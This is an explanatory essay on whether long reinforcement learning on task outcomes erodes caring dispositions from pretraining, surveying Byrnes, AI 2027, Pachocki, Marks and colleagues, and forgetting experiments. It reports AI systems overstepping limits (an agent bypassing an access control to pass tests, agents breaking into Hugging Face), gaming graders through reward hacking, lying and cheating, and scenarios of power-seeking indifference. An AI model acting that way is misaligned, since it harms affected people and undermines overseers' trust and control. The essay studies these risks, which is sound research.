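# Does Long Reinforcement Learning on Task Outcomes Wear Away Dispositions Learned in Pretraining?

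## How a model gets its dispositions and what later training does to them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. In later stages, they train it to be an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. A growing amount of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely.

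Pretraining gives models dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or judge in certain ways, such as honesty or concern for the people an action affects. Models learn most of them from the training text rather than from anything a developer specified. Reinforcement learning on tasks often rewards only success, so it is unclear what a long run of it does to tendencies that earn no reward. Researchers disagree, and much of the disagreement is about how the two kinds of training work.

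### Pretraining teaches a model to simulate people

Predicting text well requires more than memorizing phrases. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28. A network can continue it correctly only if it has learned some procedure for multiplying large numbers.

The same pressure applies to text about people. Marks and colleagues had a base model, a network fresh from pretraining, complete a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has wanted the same job for months, and in the model's continuation he gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions. To produce that, the network has to track what Linda believes, what David wants, and what a person in his position might do. A character that a model has learned to simulate in this way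 is usually called a persona.

A base model has no single attitude to people. It will probably continue a hospice nurse's diary with tenderness and a fraudulent email with more fraud. The care for humans that pretraining produces is a tendency of the characters the model simulates. Many of the people in human writing care about others to some degree, so many of the characters do too, in proportions that shift with the prompt. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any aims of its own apart from its characters.

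### The stages after pretraining

A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

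Prompting alone can make a pretrained model behave somewhat like an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that a helpful reply became the most probable continuation. At this stage, the assistant is just another character whose words the model predicts.

Developers go further by changing the network itself. Many begin with midtraining, which is more text prediction on documents they have selected, such as mathematics, code, or descriptions of how an AI system ought to behave. Then comes post-training, the general name for everything that turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Lambert divides it into three methods:

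- In instruction fine-tuning the model imitates example answers token by token, and so picks up the question-and-answer format.
- In preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The main model then trains toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert thinks this works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.
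- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, a program computes the reward, for instance by running unit tests on code or checking a number against the known answer.

In practice, the order of training stages is looser than a list suggests. Developers go through many rounds and mix in character training, which aims to give the model a chosen set of traits, often from a written constitution or specification. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a common arrangement in which AI graders check a model's actions against such a document during goal-oriented reinforcement learning and reward it accordingly. Training at a leading laboratory therefore probably doesn't reward outcomes alone, though arguments about erosion usually start from the case where it does.

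### One step of outcome-based reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a company's billing program. The model makes eight separate attempts, each a long text containing its reasoning, its edits to the code and the commands it ran. A test program checks the results. The three attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and the five that fail get 0.

The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The algorithm compares every attempt with that average, and the difference is the attempt's advantage: 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 for a pass, and 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 for a failure. It then changes the network's parameters, written θ, in the direction

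$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_i$ is attempt number $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt. The logarithm of this probability is a sum over the attempt's tokens. Every token in a passing attempt therefore gets the same weight, +0.625, and every token in a failing attempt gets −0.375. Nothing in the formula picks out which of several thousand tokens earned the pass. The passing attempts become more likely as wholes.

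Group relative policy optimization, a common variant, divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.484 here, which gives +1.29 and −0.77). Many developers also add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. When all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the step.

The model's motives don't affect this calculation. Suppose that in one passing attempt the model reasoned about the customers whom the bug had overcharged, and in another it treated the repair as a puzzle. In the third, it wrote code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. All three attempts get +0.625. Suppose also that one failing attempt ran out of time because the model stopped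 to draft a warning to the customers. The warning gets −0.375, along with everything else in that attempt. A single step like this changes the model very little. Over many steps, chance associations between a trait and success may largely cancel out, but this doesn't apply to a trait that regularly uses up time.

A pass or a fail also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pretraining. This is some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning could rewrite a model's whole character in detail, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could change one tendency a lot, because pushing repeatedly in the same direction takes little information.

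### How much of this training developers now do

The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were trained with very little reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale* estimates that it brought the total cost of training to about 1.01 times the cost of the base model.

At least one developer, the coding-tool maker Cursor, has since used more compute for reinforcement learning than went into pretraining the base model. Cursor disclosed this about its Composer 1.5 model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied says the same of frontier laboratories in general, but this is an inference, because Cursor's disclosure covers only one specialised model.

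The evidence for the largest laboratories is less direct. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of the base model's errors in predicting text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, most of the difference presumably comes from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the same index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news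 report on Kaplan's figures.

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* traces 18 months of OpenAI's gains, through o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* likewise suggests that OpenAI, short of time, scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

Scores like these show what the later training achieved, but they probably make the amount of training look larger than it was. *How well does RL scale* attributes most of the gain in the early reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times longer. Reinforcement learning made those chains useful, but most of the compute they require is used when people run the model rather than during training.

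Pretraining has also advanced. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) still describes most other methods as "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from prediction. The ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining in frontier models is therefore uncertain, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

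The absolute amount is still large. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are task settings with their own graders. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company believes flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that groups without large budgets are losing the ability to do complete post-training at the frontier, much as they had lost the ability to do pretraining by early 2023.

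### Why slight care might matter

Part of the interest in this subject comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that even a slight concern for weaker beings might lead a very powerful AI to spare humanity, because doing so would take so little of its resources. In the discussion of Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that guarding against human interference would take much less than a trillionth of the resources of even a moderately advanced civilisation. In a later exchange, *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he still put the probability of AI killing us at 50%, including cases where a system cares a little and people die anyway, for instance in a conflict during a takeover. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, argues that caring about people in the right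 way is a narrow target, so partly humanlike values need not leave any share of the future to humans. Even if Christiano is right, an AI's concern for people can only protect them if it survives training, and he grants that an AI will eventually stop being kind if it trains for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability.

### Inherited and installed dispositions

The care in Christiano's argument could come from two sources, each with different evidence. Some dispositions are inherited from human text without any developer asking for them. Marks and colleagues collect examples that seem hard to explain otherwise. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. Not all inherited dispositions are benign. When the researchers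 gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a secret goal, it completed the thought with the goal of making paperclips, a common motive in stories about AI takeover.

Developers install other dispositions through preference tuning, character training or rewards for following a specification. A typical example is refusing to help with weapons. The line between these dispositions and those learned in pretraining is blurred. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the network already simulates. An assistant's honesty would then come partly from honest people in the pretraining text and partly from graders who rewarded honest answers. Midtraining on documents about well-behaved AI systems blurs the line further, because it uses text prediction, as pretraining does, to instill dispositions the developer wants.

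Most experiments on whether traits last measure installed traits, because a researcher who trains a trait into a model knows what data produced it and can measure its strength before and after further training. Care inherited from pretraining has no such baseline. A base model's kindness varies with the prompt, and pretraining a second model on text without kind people in it, for comparison, would be expensive and perhaps impossible.

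Applying results on installed traits to inherited care therefore requires an assumption about how similar the two are, and those results could overstate or understate how easily inherited care is lost. Care learned from the whole of human writing may be tied to the model's general knowledge of people, which would make it harder to remove than a trait learned from a few thousand examples. But it may also be easier to lose, because no later reward reinforces it. Pachocki leans toward the second view. He says the weakness of methods that rely on what a model generalises from its pretraining data is that they are not robust to further optimisation.

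## The case that long reinforcement learning wears care away

The broadest argument that care will erode comes from Steven Byrnes, who mainly researches the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does. Pachocki's essay and AI 2027, a detailed 2025 forecast written as a story, describe more closely what might happen inside a language model.

### Imitation as the source of good behaviour

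In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that random text almost never adds up to a skilful plan, so if an AI's output forms part of one, something must have led the AI to it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he claims that only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI produces what a skilled human would produce in that situation, or it searches for a way to bring about an outcome that past rewards have led it to want. He thinks present language models get their abilities almost entirely in the first way.

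Language models imitate more directly than people do. People copy what they want to copy, so someone may try skateboarding if a person they admire takes it up, but may lose interest if they despise the skateboarder. During pretraining, a network that sees the letter "a" come next becomes more likely to output "a" there. Byrnes thinks this is why people can trust a language model's kindness roughly as far as they would trust the same behaviour in a person. Kindness in internet text isn't usually the first step of a betrayal, and a model that imitates the text inherits that pattern.

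Behaviour learned from reward does not inherit care for others from people. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but those facts don't make the observer care whether he gets any. Most people do care a little, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. If an AI's reward covers only success at tasks, knowing people's feelings helps it predict and manipulate them but gives it no reason to treat them well.

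Reward also favours any method that raises the score. A program called PlayFun paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. Byrnes expects the same pressure to alter moral rules. A rule against lying would become a rule against getting caught, because a grader can only penalise the lies it detects.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes sorts language models' behaviour into three groups: niceness that lasts when the situation changes, niceness that would give way to betrayal if a good opportunity came up, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent text. After pretraining, there is much more of the lasting niceness than of the treacherous kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then removes most of the grumpy and incoherent text, but it doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds of niceness because raters can't tell them apart. Reinforcement learning with verifiable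 rewards selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share at the expense of the other two groups. Developers would get more competent models, but with a worse ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness. He thinks they can reduce this tradeoff by fixing faulty training environments and supervising more closely, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

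This is a sketch with no measurements. Byrnes cites heavy users who found the newer reasoning models more prone to lying and cheating than earlier models. He also says that some early training environments let models succeed by cheating, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted this. Models evidently learn to cheat when training rewards it. A general argument for erosion must also cover environments where only honest work passes the tests, and what happens there is less clear.

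### How fast imitation might lose its influence

Byrnes uses a made-up example to show how much of a model's ability he credits to pretraining. Suppose a network with random parameters has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and verifiable rewards to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and all later training about 8. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he adds that even if reinforcement learning used half the training compute, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.

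He finds these figures reassuring about present models but worrying about later ones. If such a small contribution from reinforcement learning already causes its typical problems, a larger one should cause more. He contrasts newer models with Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which had gone through no reinforcement learning and was badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way. He thinks newer models more often fail by pursuing a goal ruthlessly.

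But bits may be the wrong measure, because changing a tendency can take very little information. A commenter on the 2026 post made this point about goals rather than facts, and added that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes niceness. Byrnes replied that he couldn't derive one from first principles either, though some data now exist. He also pointed out that pretraining supplies more than facts. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat has learned something close to a goal.

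The readability of a model's reasoning may indicate the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning. Outcome reward gives a model no reason to keep its chain of thought in plain language, so Byrnes takes the fact that most are still readable as a sign that imitation dominates. The short forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* notes instead that chains of thought become less readable under strong reinforcement learning, and concludes that such training does more than choose among human-like personas. Neither observation is direct evidence about care, since a model could reason in an odd shorthand and still treat people well.

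Byrnes considers the argument about language models secondary. He expects the main danger to come from "brain-like" AI, which would learn through reward and planning. He thinks it would resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games this way, more than a language model. Such a system would never imitate human text, so it would have no inherited care to lose. He doesn't think language models can become as capable as such a system. If they do, he expects it will be because developers let reward determine much more of their behaviour, which would remove the main reason they are fairly safe today.

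In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes takes this argument to an extreme. Suppose millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed simulation and develop new sciences, as humanity has since 30,000 BC. They would have to keep changing their own parameters, and they would need some test of which new ideas to keep. Over the centuries, that test would account for more of their behaviour and pretraining for less. A commenter replied that developers could continue character training throughout, and that a model might interpret new experience in the light of its existing values, as people do. The commenter thought the models would more likely than not stay nice. Byrnes remained sceptical about cases where the learning has no limit. Much of their disagreement is about whether a system can pursue goals very effectively while its existing values guide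 what it learns. No present model has gone through anything like the process Byrnes describes.

### The steps in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of models. It labels its account of how the models' values change as best-guess speculation. The account starts out similar to the persona selection model. In the story, alignment training succeeds in making the model consistently play one of the characters it can simulate, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

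The trouble starts with agency training, which teaches a model called Agent-3 to act on its own and complete tasks. It distorts the assistant's character in several ways:

- The meaning of a value changes. Agent-3 stops counting a false statement as dishonest if the statement is a convenient turn of phrase, or if it isn't sure whether the statement is true.
- The trade-offs between values change. Agent-3 reasons that it is supposed to be helpful and harmless as well as honest, so it may lie when a task requires it.
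- Useful subgoals become final goals. Agent-3 learns to gather information, accumulate resources and flatter people, at first because these things make it a better assistant. Tracing each subgoal back to that purpose uses up computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training makes it rarer until it almost never happens. The subgoals carry on without it.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion document, the project's leader Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) explains why training might push in this direction without anyone intending it. In his example, the developers specify that Agent-3 should act in the best interests of humanity, but most of its training consists of research and coding for the company. A model that took the instruction seriously would sometimes stop to consider whether the company's work was good for humanity. If it decided that the work was harmful and complained, the developers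 would probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. Even if they never noticed, the reflection would take time away from the task. Training therefore favours a model that believes the company's work is good for everyone. Such a model would still profess concern for humanity, but the concern would no longer affect anything it did.

Kokotajlo describes a toy experiment relevant to whether subgoals can become final goals. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it toward the corner. It had learned to pursue something that only correlated with reward. But this network never had the intended goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a subgoal can displace an established value, as the scenario requires.

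By the time Agent-3 is in use, it may be behaving well mainly because it has learned what its graders like. Ajeya Cotra had earlier argued that human feedback could teach a model to behave this way. Further training might then have little effect on the model's real goals, because its behavior would already satisfy the graders.

The next model, Agent-4, begins as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through a far larger training run. Most of the run rewards simulated companies of Agent-4 copies for completing long, difficult tasks. A small part is meant to train honesty, but the graders can't tell honest statements from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Its original identity becomes unrecognizable. Agent-4 ends up with drives to write code that works, solve problems, and gain knowledge and power, and it cares about people's preferences about as much as most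 people care about insects' preferences.

The forecasters were much less sure of this than the story suggests. Kokotajlo calls it an open question whether reinforcement learning washes out goals that a model learned from its training text. He and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behaviour of a model like Agent-3. Their estimates were 25%, 5% and 40% for the written specification, and 70%, 40% and 50% for an unintended version of what the developers wrote or wanted.

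All three gave at least 80% to a compromise in which the model follows different goals in different circumstances. In Kokotajlo's example, a model ignores its specification 95% of the time and obeys it only where the instructions are explicit and unambiguous. He compares it to a person absorbed in their career who would still make sacrifices to save a child drowning nearby. Care of this kind might protect people from blatant harm but would do little to prevent harm the model could explain away.

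### Pachocki on motivated reasoning

Pachocki says that alignment based on pretraining lacks robustness. He imagines a model whose thoughts are generally good and which is then trained heavily on very hard objectives. The model can learn motivated reasoning, bending those good-seeming thoughts to reach a conclusion that serves the objective.

The billing task from earlier shows how outcome reward could teach this. Suppose an access control blocks the repair. In seven of the eight attempts, the model reasons that it lacks permission, stops, and fails the task. In the eighth, it reasons that the overcharged customers deserve a quick repair, bypasses the control, and passes the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. Training raises the probability of everything in the eighth attempt, including the sentence about the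 customers. After many such steps, the model might mention customers' interests more often, because doing so has become a reliable way to justify whatever earns reward.

Pachocki offers little evidence from real systems. He says recent cybersecurity incidents were likely an example, but they involved a competitor's model. He thinks the other main approach, rewarding good conduct during reinforcement learning, has a different weakness, because it depends on which situations the graders cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they followed a rule against manipulating people but overstepped other limits and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This resembles Kokotajlo's model that obeys only explicit instructions, though one incident can't show how common the pattern is.

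Pachocki worries that progress on alignment may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence. He doesn't argue that alignment must get worse as training grows. He describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives some of the credit to advances OpenAI had long been working on. Motivated reasoning might also become harder to catch, because OpenAI looks for it partly by reading chains of thought, and Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less.

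### Three different claims about what happens to a trait

People who expect care to erode tend to switch between three claims: that traits fade when they don't affect reward, that training removes traits that reduce reward, and that traits keep their names but change in meaning. These claims lead to different predictions, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Fading is a claim about reward-orthogonal dispositions, which make no difference to expected reward. If it is correct, a model should become less kind even when it trains only on tasks where kindness never gets in the way of success. The loss should grow with the amount of training, and other unrewarded habits from pretraining should weaken too. Byrnes seems to have this in mind when he writes that reinforcement learning dilutes niceness, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Reward could instead add new behaviour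 while leaving the old intact, so that imitation accounts for a smaller share of what the model does. The model would then be as kind as ever in ordinary conversation but would lack care in the long tasks it had learned through reward.

Training pushes against a trait whenever the trait lowers the reward, so it should weaken some traits and leave others intact. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two parts of harmlessness. A model can refrain from threatening to kill users without becoming less helpful, so that habit should last. Refusing to help with an unethical scheme may lower its helpfulness score, so that habit should weaken unless developers reward the refusals or take such cases out of training. Kokotajlo also gives reasons to doubt that training will remove everything that conflicts with reward. Training has a finite number of steps, the conflicts may be too rare to matter, and reward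 doesn't constrain what a model does in situations unlike those it trained on.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a caring habit fades from neglect or because it lowers reward. As in the billing example, time spent on the people affected can lower reward, so in long tasks there may be few caring habits that have no effect on it. A researcher who wants to test fading from neglect alone needs tasks where showing the trait doesn't lower reward.

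If training changes what a value means, the model should describe its values much as before while its conduct drifts, especially where graders can't check it, so a questionnaire would miss the change. Experiments on reinterpretation therefore have to compare what a model says with what it does in cases where a looser reading of a word like "honest" would earn more reward. AI 2027 and Pachocki rely mainly on reinterpretation and on the claim that training weakens care when care lowers reward. Byrnes relies mainly on the second claim. None of them says much about how care would fade just because training doesn't reinforce it, so the case for erosion is strongest where care lowers reward.

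The premises also differ in whether they concern current or future models. Byrnes says that models up to mid-2026 get most of their abilities from imitation and are already ruthless at times. Pachocki's warning about motivated reasoning also applies to current models. But Byrnes's claim that imitation would matter much less in far more capable language models is a prediction. Agent-4's near-total indifference depends on further assumptions, including that it thinks in internal vectors that people can't read and that the AIs overseeing it can't keep up. Experiments on current models can test whether traits fade, disappear under pressure or change meaning, but they can't establish that the process would go as far as near-total indifference.

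Byrnes's premise about present models could also stop being true. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play and quickly surpassed what people had worked out over centuries. In mid-2026, he thought reinforcement learning had done nothing comparable for language models, because mathematicians could understand the models' new results using concepts they already had. If reinforcement learning starts to give models large bodies of knowledge that no human had, his argument implies that their inherited care should be weakening too.

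## The case that dispositions from pretraining persist

People who expect care to last doubt Byrnes's prediction that reward will displace imitation as training grows. They think reward mostly modifies what the model has already learned by imitation. Training can probably increase reward more easily by adjusting a character the network can already simulate than by developing a new kind of agent. If so, a model could become much more capable and still keep its original character.

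### Why training might reuse a character

A network that simulates a character already has mechanisms for pursuing goals, and it can produce a new agent by changing the character's aims, beliefs and circumstances. Post-training rarely requires more than this, because nearly all of it consists of conversations between a user and an assistant and rewards behavior that a knowledgeable, helpful person might show. Marks and colleagues also think that deep learning tends to adapt a network's existing mechanisms. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates.

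Networks can learn to pursue goals without simulating anyone, as AlphaZero did, but it is easier for a pretrained network to simulate a humanlike character, as long as such a character can do the task well. Marks and colleagues suggest that this might not hold for tasks very unlike anything people do, such as interpreting raw genomic data or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories.

Some of the best evidence for reuse comes from emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and the models' replies in unrelated conversations began to express a wish to harm humans. According to the persona selection model, this happens because a character who writes such code unprompted might be malicious, so training on the code makes the assistant more like a malicious character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure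 code explicitly, the broad misalignment didn't appear, presumably because writing the code was then just following instructions.

Studies of the networks' internal activity also suggest that dispositions from pretraining persist. In GPT-4o, the feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In one comparison of models before and after post-training, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would exaggerate the overlap.

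This is good evidence that the network can still simulate the range of characters it learned in pretraining, but much weaker evidence that the assistant stays kind. A network that can simulate a hospice nurse can also simulate a fraudster, and a little training on insecure code was enough to bring out a bad character. If the persona selection model is right, rewarding honest work should preserve a conscientious character, while rewarding cheating could change the assistant's character faster than gradual dilution of its pretrained dispositions would.

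### Whether anything besides the character has aims

If the network has aims of its own, a caring assistant may not be much protection. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

- On the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation. All the aims belong to the characters, much as the laws of physics have no aims but people do.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds their attention, even if none of the characters wants to do that.
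- On the actor view, another humanlike character is playing the assistant and may have its own agenda. A variant is that the network is telling a story about the assistant, and the story could be one in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted.
- On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off.

Experiments don't yet settle which view is closest to the truth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they were part of a data file, much as a base model would. This counts against the strong shoggoth view that the model is an agent with its own goals, because such an agent would presumably show some sign of those goals outside conversations.

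Another test fits less well with the idea that the network only predicts text. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model had to predict how the coin landed. It predicted the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two sides roughly equal probability. The assistant's preferences had somehow spread to text it wasn't writing. They may have affected the whole simulation, or the network may have acquired similar preferences itself.

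Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide to how assistants behave. They call this an intuitive impression and offer no measurement. They expect that a massive increase in post-training would make models less like their base models and could give them aims that don't belong to any character. Their disagreement with Byrnes is therefore mostly about how far present training has gone.

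Pretraining may also pass on traits from earlier AI systems. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that developers probably train new models partly on the successful answers and reasoning of older ones. In some experiments, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Training on older models' text could renew a caring character in each generation, but it could equally pass on bad habits that an older model learned from reward, because developers choose most of this text for its success at tasks.

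### Why learning from one's own attempts changes less

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows at least occasionally, whereas training it to imitate someone else's answers, as in instruction fine-tuning, can make it more likely to write text it would almost never have produced.

Suppose a model considers the customers and passes the billing task in 30% of its attempts, treats the task as a puzzle and passes in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. If training keeps only the passing attempts, the new model considers the customers in 75% of its attempts and treats the task as a puzzle in 25%, the same 3:1 ratio as before. A model that imitated an outside expert who always treated the task as a puzzle would also pass every time, but it would no longer consider the customers. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 1.3 bits for the model that keeps the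 3:1 ratio and about 3.3 bits for the one that imitates the expert.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a general version of this. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\Pi$ the set of behaviors the model can represent, and $P^*$ the set of behaviors that always earn a reward of 1. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning of the kind described earlier converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, P^* \cap\, \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

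which is the always-successful behavior closest to the starting model. This happens without any KL penalty. One condition is that blending two behaviors in $\Pi$ always gives another behavior in $\Pi$, which real networks don't generally satisfy, so the theorem explains a tendency but guarantees nothing about a particular model.

Experimental results mostly support the case for persistence. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As the reinforcement learning versions improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. The imitation versions also improved, but their scores on unrelated tests fell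 substantially, especially when the training task was mathematics.

KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. In the small network, the researchers could work out which correct labels were closest to what the network already produced. Training the network on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

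Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task (following instructions, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown) and tested it on the others, on harder mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the rest, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

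| Model and trained task | Gain, imitation | Drop, imitation | Gain, reinforcement learning | Drop, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
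| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm produced smaller gains but still caused little forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mainly from training on fresh attempts by the current model. Imitating correct attempts that the starting model had produced before training wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. A small Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 0.3 under reinforcement learning. Generating new attempts at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting.

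The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. In a simulation with simple probability curves, they found that reinforcement learning started to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. Their training runs lasted two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples, so they are weak evidence about a long run on tasks the model can barely do at first.

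Most of these tests measure skills and knowledge, not values. The safety questions come closest to measuring values, but they mainly test refusals that developers trained into the model, and Chen and colleagues average the scores with those from the other tasks. A model can also stop acting kindly without losing any of its knowledge of how a kind person acts.

### What survives when several habits compete

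Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied the style in which a model solves a problem, which is closer to a disposition. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems, whatever the format.

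In every mixture the researchers tried, reinforcement learning amplified one format from pretraining and suppressed the others, often during the first pass through the problems. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and soon used the second almost exclusively. The amplified format was usually, but not always, the one that had been most accurate at the start. After the researchers doubled the amount of one format in pretraining, a model settled on that format even though it was less accurate, and ended up with a lower score.

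These results support the claim that reinforcement learning draws on pretraining, since the winning format was always one the model had already learned. But they are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning preserves the original mix of behavior. Several formats could give correct answers, and a model that stayed strictly with the solution nearest its starting point would have kept using all of them. If caring and indifferent ways of working compete as these formats did, one could almost disappear during training even though both can pass. A stronger KL penalty preserved some of the ordinary-language solutions with about the same accuracy, so developers may be able to limit this effect.

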